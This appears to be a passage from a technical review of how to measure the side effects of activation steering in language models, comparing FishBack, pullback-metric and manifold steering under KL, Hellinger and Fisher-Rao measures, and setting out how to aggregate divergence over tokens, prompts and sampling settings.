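To test whether the Jacobian is necessary, the researchers also used F, the metric for the last layer, at the earlier layers. On GPT-2 Small and Qwen, this produced 1.35 to 3.56 times as much off-target KL as FishBack, depending on the layer. On Llama, the F version reached too few targets for a firm conclusion. At the early and middle layers of both larger models, its direction had a cosine of about 0.95 with q, so F alone hardly corrected the plain step. Omitting the Jacobian did more harm at layers closer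 to the output. This is odd because fewer layers remain there for the Jacobian to account for, and Wang and colleagues don't explain it.

### Why the gain disappears at the deepest 8B layers

At the earliest layers, FishBack's advantage was significant in 15 of 17 combinations of concept and comparison method for Llama and 15 of 18 for Qwen. It was significant in only 1 of 18 at layer 24 of Llama and 2 of 18 at layer 27 of Qwen. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to G's eigenvalues becoming more even. The ratio of the largest to the smallest falls about threefold in Llama and fortyfold in Qwen between the earliest and deepest layers.

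This explanation fits Llama poorly. The eigenvalue ratio barely changes, from about 4,000 at layer 16 to 3,900 at layer 24, but the number of significant results falls from 10 to 1. A ratio of 3,900 would still allow a reduction of up to almost a thousandfold. Wang and colleagues also point to the position of q relative to the eigenvectors, which predicts the gain in individual cases at the deepest layers of both larger models. At the deepest layer of GPT-2 Small, however, the corresponding correlation is negative, and FishBack's advantage is significant in all 18 combinations.

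Another possible cause is that FishBack changes the calculated direction before applying it. That direction can raise the concept probability very slowly, so the method splits it into a part along q and a part perpendicular to q, then recombines them in fixed proportions. The resulting step has a cosine similarity with q of 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models.

Getting these proportions wrong can undo most of the reduction in side effects. For a given target effect, the predicted side effects are a parabola in the amount of sideways movement. They are lowest at the optimal amount, and at twice that amount they are as large as for the plain step, which has no sideways movement. In the two-coordinate case, the best step has a cosine of 0.71 with q. Forcing the cosine to 0.5 multiplies the sideways movement by 1.74 and lowers the predicted reduction in side effects from a hundredfold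 to 1.8-fold.

Wang and colleagues report the median cosine between q and the calculated direction at each layer. These cosines imply that FishBack's sideways movement is 0.4 to 1.6 times the calculated amount on GPT-2 Small and 1.6 to 2.0 times at the early and middle layers of the larger models. At the deepest layers, it is 2.5 times in Llama and 3.1 times in Qwen. The gain disappears at the layers where the overshoot is greatest. This pattern is only suggestive, because damping shrinks the calculated sideways movement, so the true optimum is higher than these figures imply. Repeating the experiment with the original proportions would show how much of the decline comes from the recombination.

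### Predicting the saving in advance

Picozzi used G to predict, before steering, how much a damped G-based step would reduce side effects. The prediction is the ratio of a plain gradient step's predicted side effects to those of the damped step, with both steps having the same target effect. In the two-coordinate case, damping at a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue lowers this ratio only from about 100 to 97.

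His targets are differences in log-probability between a preferred and a rejected continuation, such as a true and a false capital city. The test covered 11 models from six families, with three targets, three depths, three step sizes and 12 contexts per target. He adjusted the steps until both methods changed the target by the same amount, then compared their KL divergences. Of the 3,564 possible comparisons, 3,515 were usable.

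On average, plain steps caused about 12 times as much divergence as G-based steps a quarter of the way through the model, 11 times as much halfway and 7 times as much at three-quarters. The measured ratio was 0.967 times the predicted one at the median, which slightly overstates the accuracy of the predictions. When every model counts equally, the measured ratio averages about 84% of the predicted one. The shortfall grows with step size, and the largest steps reach 76%, which would still turn a predicted tenfold reduction in divergence into a 7.6-fold one.

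Picozzi also followed longer paths, recalculating both directions after every step. Across 216 prompts and 16 models, the average KL divergence accumulated along the plain paths was 11 to 127 times as large as along the other paths, depending on the model and target. However, the largest change in log-odds was 0.4, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 14%. Accumulated KL is the sum of the divergences of each small step, rather than the divergence between the start and end of the path. Because KL grows with the square of the distance, splitting a straight path into ten equal steps gives a sum about a tenth of the start-to-end divergence, so these ratios can't be compared directly with FishBack's.

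The tests closest to practical steering used small instruction-tuned Qwen models. At the same average target effect over 12 prompts, G-based steering produced 8 to 74 times less off-target divergence when the aim was to reduce flattery, 30 to 190 times less for true statements about capital cities, and 4 to 550 times less for writing style. Because only the average was matched, the target effect may have differed on individual prompts.

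### Why the gains differ so much

FishBack's gains over other methods are mostly factors of 1.4 to 3.6, while Picozzi's are often ten or more. Part of the difference comes from what each method is compared with. Picozzi mainly compares his method with a plain gradient, and even his version of CAA averages gradients instead of taking the difference between activations. If ordinary CAA vectors avoid some of the gradient's faults, his ratios overstate what a CAA user would gain. But this can't be the whole explanation, because FishBack also gains little over a plain gradient, which Wang and colleagues test by replacing G with the identity.

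The size of the target change matters too. FishBack has to raise the concept probability to as much as 0.9, where a local approximation is less reliable. Picozzi's steps are mostly small, so they stay closer to the conditions under which the formula was derived.

The studies also measure side effects differently. Wang and colleagues' score excludes probability that leaks from the verb pairs to unrelated tokens. Plain steering typically causes such leakage, so FishBack may prevent more disturbance than its ratios show. Picozzi's test of predicted savings uses the KL divergence of the whole output, which includes leakage.

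FishBack's fixed proportions probably reduce its gains further. Since the studies change all these things at once, we can't tell from their results how much each contributes. A useful next experiment would run both methods on the same prompts and score them with the same off-target divergence, for small and large target changes.

### The method minimises its own score

The most serious objection to this evidence is that it is circular. All three methods choose steps that minimise KL divergence, and the studies then evaluate them mainly by KL divergence. When the theorems' assumptions hold, the methods guarantee a lower score.

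The experiments are still informative because they test whether a local formula works in real networks and over useful distances. At the deepest layers of the 8B model, it mostly didn't. Even where it did, a lower KL divergence doesn't show that the avoided changes would have harmed anyone. A method could lower the divergence by preventing many harmless swaps between synonyms while leaving a rare but dangerous change untouched.

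A few of the measures are less circular. Dual steering also preserved the rank order of the outcomes and the total probability of the pairs, neither of which it optimises directly. But both measures come from the same next-token distributions, and neither tests whether the model can perform its tasks. Picozzi's measure of "capability retention" in the instruction-tuned models is itself a KL divergence on neutral prompts.

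Picozzi measured capability separately in an experiment that fine-tuned the weights of a 70-million-parameter model. Measured by KL divergence, a standard optimiser with a KL penalty changed the outputs on held-out prompts 1.57 times as much as the geometry-based method did. The separate measures of task transfer and capability retention did not support a broader conclusion, so he claims only that the method preserves local outputs. The test was small and used fine-tuning rather than steering, but it shows that a lower KL divergence need not come with a demonstrable gain in capability.

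The evidence also covers a narrow range of targets. FishBack's contexts all call for a verb, and steering only changes the verb's form. Reducing flattery or changing a writing style is closer to what people want from steering, but the evidence there comes from small models. It is still unclear whether the method can make a large model more honest over a whole conversation with smaller side effects.

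### Computing cost and unusual activations

A CAA vector takes some computation to construct, but applying it requires only one addition per token. On the larger models, FishBack has to find the leading directions of G again for each context, and each of its 30 steps then adds the equivalent of about two partial forward passes. The total GPU time reported by Wang and colleagues works out to about 86 seconds per case for Llama and 123 for Qwen. Repeating this for every token of a long answer would be impractical. Picozzi reduces the computation by calculating one update from a few prompts and reusing it on others.

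The direction with the smallest predicted side effects may also move the model's activations outside their usual range. A step whose direction has a cosine of c with q must be 1/c times as long as a plain step to have the same first-order effect on the target. FishBack's steps are therefore about twice as long as plain ones on the larger models and 3.3 times as long on GPT-2 Small. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, the calculated direction has a median cosine of 0.13 with q, so without the fixed proportions the step would be nearly eight times as long as a plain one.

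G has no term for how unusual an activation is. Steering by it favours directions that hardly affect the next token, but ordinary text may never move the model in those directions. The later layers may then respond in ways that the local formula can't predict, or the altered activation may affect later tokens through attention. FishBack's off-target score covers only one next-token distribution, so it would miss the effect on later tokens. Shih and colleagues had already found that successful steering vectors can be tens of times longer than the natural change at the same position, and favouring directions with little effect on the next token could make this worse.

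Damping can partly remedy this. If the reference metric R were the inverse covariance of ordinary activations instead of the identity, it would penalise movement most in the directions where activations vary least. Picozzi considers a metric of this type but uses the identity in his steering experiments.

### Whether Hellinger or Fisher-Rao would choose better steps

None of the three studies uses the Hellinger or Fisher-Rao distance to score steering. For small steps, KL divergence and both distances lead to the same choice of direction because they depend on the same matrix G. The results therefore support the local geometry these measures share, but give no reason to prefer either distance to KL as a final score.

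For large changes, the choice matters, and forward KL has an advantage. In the earlier example, "father" and "mother" together had a probability of 0.5, and steering had to make "mother" 99 times as likely as "father". If steering could produce any distribution, minimizing forward KL would keep the pair's total at 0.5, with no off-target change. Minimizing Hellinger distance would lower the total from 0.5 to 1/3 and give the rest to unrelated tokens, as the leaky intervention did in that example.

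The size of the leak depends on the Bhattacharyya overlap between the old and new splits of the pair, which is about 0.71. To maximise the overall overlap, steering multiplies the pair's probability by the square of 0.71, about 0.5, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The pair's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 out of a total of 0.75, which is a third after rescaling. This minimises both the Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances, because both depend on the overall overlap. Merging the pairs before computing either distance is therefore as important for choosing large interventions as for scoring them.

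## Does the path taken matter as well as the distance covered?

A model steered at one fixed strength produces only the distribution at that strength. Weaker settings matter too, because people usually find a working coefficient by raising it gradually, and they often stop partway. As the coefficient rises, the next-token distribution traces a path from p to q. Two paths with the same endpoints can have different lengths and pass through very different distributions.

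### The length of a path

Let p(t) be the distribution at time t, running from p at t = 0 to q at t = 1. Adding up the Fisher lengths of all the small steps gives the length of the path:

L = ∫₀¹ √( Σ_i ṗ_i² / p_i ) dt

where ṗ_i is the rate at which p_i changes. The same length comes from the activations at the steered layer, because the pullback metric G gives each small step dh the length of its effect on the output:

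L = ∫₀¹ √( ḣᵀ G ḣ ) dt

A researcher can run the model at 50 points along the path and add up the Fisher-Rao distances between successive outputs. As the points get closer together, this sum approaches the path's Fisher-Rao length, L, from below. The sum of Hellinger distances approaches L/(2√2), or about 0.35 L. The accumulated KL that Picozzi reports shrinks towards zero as the steps get finer, so it is not a length.

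By the triangle inequality, the path length L is never less than d_FR(p, q). The two are equal only if the path follows the shortest route, the Fisher-Rao geodesic, without turning back.

### Three routes between the same two outputs

Suppose that "Monday", "Thursday" and "the" are the only tokens that can come next, and that steering changes their probabilities from (0.89, 0.01, 0.10) to (0.01, 0.89, 0.10). The two distributions are 2.56 apart in Fisher-Rao distance, close to the maximum of π. Three simple ways of moving between them give different results halfway:

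| Route | Midpoint | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing the probabilities | (0.450, 0.450, 0.100) | 2.58 |
| Averaging the logits | (0.327, 0.327, 0.346) | 2.73 |
| Fisher-Rao geodesic | (0.422, 0.422, 0.155) | 2.56 |

Averaging the logits makes "the" the most likely token at the midpoint, although its probability is only 0.10 at both ends. Averaging logits corresponds to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is √(0.89 × 0.01) = 0.094 for each day and 0.10 for "the". Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives the midpoint probabilities in the table.

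Ordinary steering at the last layer adds αv to the final representation z, which moves z in a straight line and changes every logit in proportion to α. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* calls this primal interpolation. Dual interpolation instead moves the average unembedding vector w̄ in a straight line.

The paper proves that each point on the primal route minimises a weighted average of the reverse KL divergences to the two ends, while each point on the dual route does the same for forward KL. Reverse KL is sensitive to new tokens and forward KL to lost ones, so the primal route emphasises what the ends have in common, like a logical AND, while the dual route keeps the options of both, like an OR. In the image-matching model, primal interpolation halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog" made a picture of a black-and-white dog much more likely than it was at either end. Dual interpolation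 spread the probability over the pictures that suited each description.

Dual interpolation minimises the weighted forward KL, which is equivalent to finding the distribution closest, by forward KL, to the mixture of the two endpoint distributions. It gives the exact mixture whenever the model can produce it, as in the three-token example. A model with 4,096 entries per representation and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens usually can't, so dual interpolation gives the closest distribution the model can produce.

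The path through the logits is only 7% longer than the geodesic, even though the probability of "the" more than triples along it. A path's length can therefore give very little information about the distributions it passes through.

### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether manifold steering, which follows a curve through the activations, produces more orderly outputs than steering along a straight line. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple arithmetic questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They averaged the layer-28 activations over all the questions with the same answer, then fitted a smooth curve through these averages, using the 64 directions in which the activations varied most. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open line for letters and ages.

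They fitted a second curve to the model's unsteered outputs to approximate the outputs it gives naturally. They first reduced each output distribution to the possible answers plus one class for everything else. They then averaged the distributions for each answer and fitted the curve to these averages on the sphere of square-root probabilities.

Length along the curve in activation space correlated closely with Hellinger length along the curve in the outputs. The correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.999, compared with 0.36 to 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations.

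They then steered the model from one answer to another through 50 points, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a short companion article from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes the same problem in the weekday task, where the model sometimes predicted tokens that weren't days.

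The rise of "the" in the three-token example may help explain this. Only a few layers come after layer 28, so a straight line through the activations there could have an effect similar to averaging the logits.

To score each path, Wurgaft and colleagues added up how far its outputs were from the curve of natural outputs:

E_BC = Σ_k min_r [ −ln BC(p_k, r) ]

Here p_k is the output at point k, and r ranges over the distributions on the curve. Each term is a Bhattacharyya distance, and a lower total means the outputs look more like unsteered ones.

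| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| E_BC, manifold steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| E_BC, linear steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

Linear steering scored about 2.8 times as high as manifold steering on average. Dividing the scores by the 50 points and converting them to Hellinger distance makes their size easier to judge. On weekdays, a typical output was about 0.08 from the nearest natural one with manifold steering and 0.14 with linear steering. On ages, the distances were about 0.31 and 0.49, so even manifold steering produced outputs well away from the curve.

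The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and minimised the squared Hellinger distance to find activations that would reproduce it. The search started from a straight line but ended closer to the activation curve in all four tasks, with R² values of 0.47 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line. This is good evidence that the bend in the activations affects the output, at least near the end of the network.

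The comparison with linear steering is harder to interpret because the two methods differed in more than their paths. Linear steering replaced the whole activation with an average over many prompts, while manifold steering changed only the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Part of linear steering's higher E_BC could therefore come from losing information about the prompt rather than from following a straight line.

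### Learning the route from output distances

Fitting these curves requires knowing the answer to each question and the order of the answers. Oozeer and colleagues tried to avoid this on the same four tasks, using the instruction-tuned version of the model. They trained an encoder, a small neural network that converts activations into new coordinates, so that the straight-line distance between two converted activations matched the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. The encoder needs a list of possible answers, but it doesn't need their order or labels for individual prompts. The steering path is the shortest route through the activations, as measured in the encoder's coordinates.

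They compared it with a straight line and with a curve like that of Wurgaft and colleagues. E_BC appears to be an average here rather than a sum, so these values can't be compared with those above.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E_BC, learned route | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| E_BC, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| E_BC, fitted curve | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
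| Final probability of target, learned route | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Final probability of target, other two | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The learned route had the lowest E_BC on weekdays and months but the highest on letters and ages. In every task it gave the target answer a higher final probability than the other two methods did.

This comparison is also unequal, as Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge, because the learned route replaces all 4,096 entries of the activation, while the other two change only 64 directions. When the researchers restricted their encoders to those 64 directions, none of the 22 versions they tested on weekdays and months did noticeably better than the straight line. Seven of those versions were trained on Hellinger distances for weekdays. How much of the activation a method replaces may therefore matter more than the metric it uses. A straight line that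 replaces the whole activation would be an obvious control, but the researchers leave this for future work.

In this study, the straight line and the fitted curve changed the same 64 directions and had nearly equal E_BC values. This casts some doubt on the advantage Wurgaft and colleagues found for the curve, but doesn't refute it, because neither method steered effectively here. For weekdays, a day was the most likely token at only 4% to 5% of the points along their paths.

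For weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues also computed the exact pullback metric, based on the Hellinger distance between outputs, and searched for the shortest route under it. That route's E_BC matched that of the encoder's route to two significant figures, and corresponding points on the two routes were on average 0.2% of the end-to-end distance apart. The encoder seems to be a good substitute for the exact metric in this task that takes much less computation. However, both searches began from the same straight line, so the routes would also agree if neither search moved far from it.

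### The shortest route skips the days in between

Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the other methods have a lower E_BC on letters and ages because they barely steer the model, so its outputs stay close to where they started. The geometry could also explain the lower E_BC, because the shortest route between two outputs need not pass through the answers in between.

Suppose there are four possible days, and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Any two such distributions are 2.70 apart in Fisher-Rao distance, whether or not the favoured days are neighbours. Going from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday takes three steps of 2.70, or 8.11 in total. The direct route lowers the probability of Monday and raises that of Thursday, and its length is only 2.70.

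The distance treats "Tuesday" and "Thursday" as unrelated tokens, so minimising it doesn't by itself make a path visit the days in order. Neighbouring days share some probability in real outputs, which shortens the ordered route, but the shortest route can still skip the days in between. Wurgaft and colleagues get ordered transitions because they restrict the path to a fitted curve.

The results for ages fit this explanation. The fitted curve passed through 95% of the ages between the two ends, and its path through the outputs had an average Hellinger length of 8.1. The learned route passed through 14% of them and had a length of 1.1, about that of the direct route between two outputs with no overlap, but its E_BC was more than twice as high. A direct route has more opportunity to leave the curve of natural outputs when there are dozens of ages to skip than when there are seven weekdays.

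Oozeer and colleagues interpret the length of 8.1 as overshooting, because the Hellinger distance can't exceed 1. That limit applies to the distance between two distributions, but the length of a path can exceed it. Two ages picked at random from 91 are about 31 years apart on average, so 8.1 is roughly 0.27 per year of age difference. This is about the size of the change in the film example, and an orderly path might well need steps that large.

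### E_BC as a measure of side effects

E_BC is low when the steered outputs resemble the model's unsteered outputs. That makes it a reasonable test of whether an intervention has broken the model, but it differs from a measure of side effects in several ways.

Because E_BC merges all tokens outside the list of answers, it misses any shift of probability among those tokens. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the seven weekday tokens had a combined probability of 0.74 on the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used. If steering moved all of the remaining 0.26 from sensible tokens to gibberish ones, E_BC would not change, but the Hellinger distance over the full vocabulary would be √0.26, or about 0.51.

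When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the weekday loop, each step also changed the distribution over non-weekday tokens. They measured this by removing the weekday tokens before computing the output probabilities. The KL divergence was smaller than with the weekday tokens included, but it still peaked seven times around the loop.

E_BC can also penalise an output that someone wants. Suppose the only natural outputs are the two ends of the route from "Monday" to "Thursday" in the three-token example. The midpoint of the mixed probabilities splits most of its probability equally between the two days, which is sensible if it is unclear which day is right. At the midpoint of the averaged logits, "the" is the most likely token. E_BC still gives the two midpoints similar scores, because their Bhattacharyya distances from the nearest end are 0.22 and 0.25 respectively.

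Conversely, a low E_BC doesn't mean an output is appropriate for the prompt. If steering makes the model answer "Friday" when the right answer is "Tuesday", the output can lie exactly on the curve. In these experiments the change of answer was intentional, but the measure would give the same score if it were accidental.

Another difficulty is that most of the curve is interpolated. The researchers fitted it through seven weekday averages and assume that the points in between are natural too. Gupta and colleagues tested the corresponding assumption for the activations. They steered the word for the day in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and added up the Hellinger distances between successive outputs. At layer 28, the output changed fairly smoothly as the activation moved around the loop, but at layer 2 it barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. For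 Llama, steps along the loop at layer 2 changed later activations 3.7 times as much between days as at the days themselves.

The researchers found little sign that the model uses the gaps between days on the loop. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. After they removed that shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters. Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation inwards from one of the two days rather than around the loop between them. So passing inside the loop does not necessarily make a straight path unnatural.

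This weakens the case for treating smooth steering at layer 28 as evidence that the model represents days on a continuous loop. The objection applies less clearly to ages, because they are much closer to a continuous scale and Gupta and colleagues studied only weekdays. Their interpretation of the sensitivity results also assumes that activations from ordinary text lie where small changes have little effect, an assumption they say needs more research.

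E_BC therefore works best for questions with a short, known list of answers, where it can detect outputs that drift away from all of them. Like the token-pair method, it doesn't extend directly to behaviours such as refusal and flattery, which have no such list.

### Measuring a detour

A simpler statistic compares the length of the path with the distance between its ends:

R = L / d_FR(p, q)

This detour ratio, R, is 1 for the shortest route and larger for any other. None of these studies reports it, but anyone who has run a model at a series of steering strengths can compute it without a list of answers or a fitted curve. It can also cover the whole vocabulary.

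In the three-token example, R is 1.01 for mixing the probabilities and 1.07 for averaging the logits, so a ratio close to 1 doesn't rule out a strange output halfway. A high ratio doesn't imply a bad route, and may be desirable for tasks with ordered answers. In the four-day example, going from Monday to Thursday through the days in between has a ratio of 3. The fitted curve on ages must have an average ratio above 7, because no direct route has a Hellinger length of more than 1.11.

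The ratio is most useful for finding changes that appear at moderate strengths and then disappear, like the peaks in token probability that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found. If a token's probability goes from 1% to 30% and back to 1%, the path has a Fisher-Rao length of at least 1.9, but comparing only the endpoints would show no change in that token's probability. Someone who tested only at full strength and then steered at half strength could get an output they had no reason to expect.

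The ratio becomes unstable when p and q are close together, so L and d_FR should appear alongside it. It should also be computed separately for each prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged their output paths over 16 prompts, which is fine for showing the overall trend but can hide detours that occur at different steering strengths on different prompts. When the ratio is high, the researcher can check which tokens are more likely partway along the path than at either end. This would distinguish an orderly passage through Tuesday and Wednesday from a temporary rise in unrelated words.

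## How should change be added up over whole responses and many prompts?

The formulas so far compare two distributions over a single next token. In use, a steered model writes hundreds of tokens in answer to each of many prompts, and the steering vector usually acts at every token. A single figure for the whole intervention has to combine thousands of these comparisons, and its value depends heavily on the method used to combine them.

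### Adding KL divergence along a response

Let P(y) be the probability that the unsteered model writes the whole response y, and Q(y) the probability that the steered model does. Each is a product of next-token probabilities, one for every token given the tokens before it (the prefix). The logarithm turns these products into sums, so the KL divergence between whole responses is a sum too:

KL(P||Q) = Σ_t E[ KL(p_t||q_t) ]

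Here p_t and q_t are the next-token distributions at position t, and E is the average over prefixes written by the unsteered model. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) call this the exact chain rule in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*. It holds no matter how strongly the tokens depend on one another. An intervention that averages 0.02 per token therefore has a total divergence of 4 over 200 tokens and 20 over 1,000.

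### Why the Hellinger distance levels off

Bhattacharyya coefficients multiply instead of adding, just as they did for repeated answers to one prompt. For T independent tokens with the same overlap BC, the overlap between whole responses is BC^T. The same formula holds for dependent tokens as long as the overlap is BC after every prefix. With BC = 0.99 at each token, the distances grow like this:

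| Tokens | BC | d_H | d_FR | KL, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.63 | 1.84 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.93 | 2.87 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 1.00 | 3.14 | 20.1 |

The last column uses the inequality KL ≥ −2 ln BC. KL keeps growing in proportion to length, while both distances approach their limits within a few hundred tokens and then differ little between interventions. For example, lowering the overlap at each token from 0.99 to 0.97 would raise d_H over 200 tokens only from 0.93 to 0.999, but it would triple the lower bound on KL to 12.2.

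A distance of 0.93 between the distributions of steered and unsteered responses means only that someone who knew both distributions could usually tell from a single response whether steering was on.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use the sequence-level distance to limit the change in the average of any score from 0 to 1 that depends on the whole response, such as whether a proof is correct. With d_H defined as above, the average can change by at most √2 d_H. At a distance of 0.93 this limit is 1.32, which is uninformative because the average can't change by more than 1 anyway. To guarantee a change of no more than 0.1 over 200 tokens, the Hellinger distance at each token would have to be at most about 0.005.

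Squared Hellinger distances have no exact chain rule. Xu and colleagues show that the sum of the expected squared distances at each token is between 1/7 and T times the squared distance between whole responses, where T is the number of tokens. For 200 tokens, the upper bound is 1,400 times the lower one. The total for a sequence is therefore best reported as KL, which has an exact chain rule.

### When a few tokens carry most of the change

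Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, then explains its answer. Steering reverses the two percentages but doesn't change the explanation that follows each word. At the first token, the KL divergence between the original and steered models is 1.76 and the Hellinger distance is 0.63. The later tokens add nothing, because after the same first word both models continue in the same way. Averaged over a 300-token response, the KL divergence is only 0.006 per token, even though the model's usual answer has changed from "Yes" to "No".

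Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found an early peak of this kind in real models. They steered for harmless ends, such as making a model more willing to help or having it answer in a particular data format. In the two models whose outputs they compared token by token, the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered versions was largest in the first few generated tokens, then quickly settled at a lower level. The steered models also refused fewer harmful requests.

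The researchers suggest that the opening words largely determine whether a model declines. The timing of the peak fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Divergence was also highest at the start on harmless prompts, so an early peak alone isn't a sign of a safety problem. But averaging over a long response could hide the peak.

Fine-tuning provides stronger evidence that a few tokens can matter this much. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve math problems. The next-token distributions were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. The average change was again largest near the start of the response, with a smaller rise near the end.

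The team then swapped tokens between the models. When the original model wrote most of the text and the trained model chose a small fraction of the tokens, accuracy gradually rose to the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's text brought accuracy back down. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers, changed many more positions. Because sparse change is not a general rule, researchers have to measure whether a particular steering vector produces it.

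The choice of distance also affects how clearly a peak shows up in an average. Suppose one intervention has a KL divergence of 0.041 at all 500 tokens of a response, while another has 2 at ten tokens and 0.001 at the rest. Their average KL is the same, but the average Hellinger distance is about 0.10 for the first and at most 0.03 for the second, so the concentrated change looks much smaller. The Hellinger distance has an upper limit, which keeps one extreme prompt from dominating an average but is a disadvantage when the extreme values are what matter.

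These cases suggest when to use each summary:

- A per-token average is suitable for comparing interventions whose responses differ in length, provided that the change is spread fairly evenly.
- A sequence total is suitable for questions about whole responses, such as how easily someone could detect steering.
- An upper quantile is suitable when a few choices may decide the outcome.

In the "Yes" and "No" example, the 99th percentile over all tokens would miss the change, because it affects only one token in 300. Taking the largest value in each response, and then a high quantile of those values over the prompts, would show it. A separate average for the first ten or so tokens would also help.

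Another option is to limit the change at every token. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) describes a method that tries several steering strengths at each token and keeps the largest one that holds KL(p||q) below a threshold. By the chain rule, a threshold of 0.01 would keep the total KL divergence for a 300-token response at or below 3. This bound requires computing p without steering at earlier positions too, because altered activations there can affect later predictions. A per-token limit prevents large changes at single tokens, but it would also prevent an intended change from "Yes" to "No".

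### Averaging over prompts

Responses differ in length, so the average change depends on whether every token or every prompt counts equally. Suppose steering causes a KL divergence of 0.5 per token in a 20-token refusal and 0.01 per token in a 980-token essay. The average over all 1,000 tokens is about 0.02. Averaging within each response first, and then over the two prompts, gives about 0.26. Averaging by prompt is usually better for describing the effect on a typical request, while averaging by token is better for describing the effect on a typical token of the model's output.

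The distances should be computed for each prompt and then averaged. If steering raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9 on one prompt and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 on another, the average distribution over the two prompts doesn't change. The Hellinger distance between the average distributions before and after steering is zero, although the distance on each prompt is 0.32.

The average change depends on the mix of prompts. If steering changes answers to legal questions a lot and answers to cooking questions hardly at all, adding more cooking questions lowers the average without changing the model. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the average and spread separately for each type of prompt.

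### Whose text supplies the prefixes

A next-token distribution depends on the text so far, which can come from the unsteered model, the steered model or a fixed source. The chain rule requires text from the unsteered model for forward KL and from the steered model for reverse KL. Computing forward KL on the steered model's text gives a valid average over those contexts, but it isn't the KL divergence between the two models' responses in either direction.

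The choice between averaging over the unsteered model's text and the steered model's text matters most when steering leads the model into situations it used to avoid. Suppose the unsteered model opens with "Well" in 1% of responses, while the steered model does so in 50% and then starts repeating itself. If the divergence over the rest of a response that opens this way is 20, such responses add 0.2 to an average over the unsteered model's text and 10 to an average over the steered model's text. Someone who wants to find new failures should therefore include text from the steered model.

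Fixed text allows the fairest comparison between several steering methods, because each method is tested on the same contexts. Xiong and colleagues used 125 responses written by a different model. However, the steered and unsteered models may well continue the same opening in similar ways, so low divergence later in a fixed response doesn't show that they would write similar responses on their own.

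The Qwen Pilot Team used text from the trained model, which shows where the original would have to change to write the same response. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses text from the steered model but scores it only with the unsteered one, by averaging −ln P over the tokens. The expected total of this score over a whole response is the reverse KL divergence plus the steered model's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are. A model that keeps repeating itself has low entropy, so its score can look good even when the divergence is large. The study therefore also scores the unsteered model's own responses for comparison.

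It computes these scores on only the first 50 tokens because steering can change the length of a response. One method lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. At a constant divergence per token, that would almost triple the total for a response. Stopping at 50 tokens removes this effect of length and still captures an early peak, but it misses any deterioration later in the response.

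### Temperature and missing tokens

Sampling temperature is the constant that divides every logit before the softmax. Lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and raising it evens out the probabilities. With the same model and steering vector, the Hellinger distance in the film example is 0.46 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.275 at 1 and 0.15 at 2.

At a temperature of zero (greedy decoding), the model always chooses its most likely token, so the Hellinger distance between two choices can only be 0 or 1. Greedy decoding is still useful for comparing texts because it removes chance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses it so that differences between steered outputs come only from the coefficient. The paper also includes a run with a coefficient of zero, where any difference from the original responses comes from the software or hardware rather than steering.

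Discarding unlikely tokens before sampling also affects the measured change. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability is at least 0.9. In the film example, this removes "awful" before steering but not afterwards. Forward KL rises from 0.277 to 0.567, reverse KL becomes infinite, and the Hellinger distance rises from 0.275 to 0.49. *Sparse but Critical* uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence partly because it stays finite in such cases, as do the Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances. The truncated distributions are the right ones for describing what users will see, but the full distributions are better for finding changes that another sampling setting could expose.

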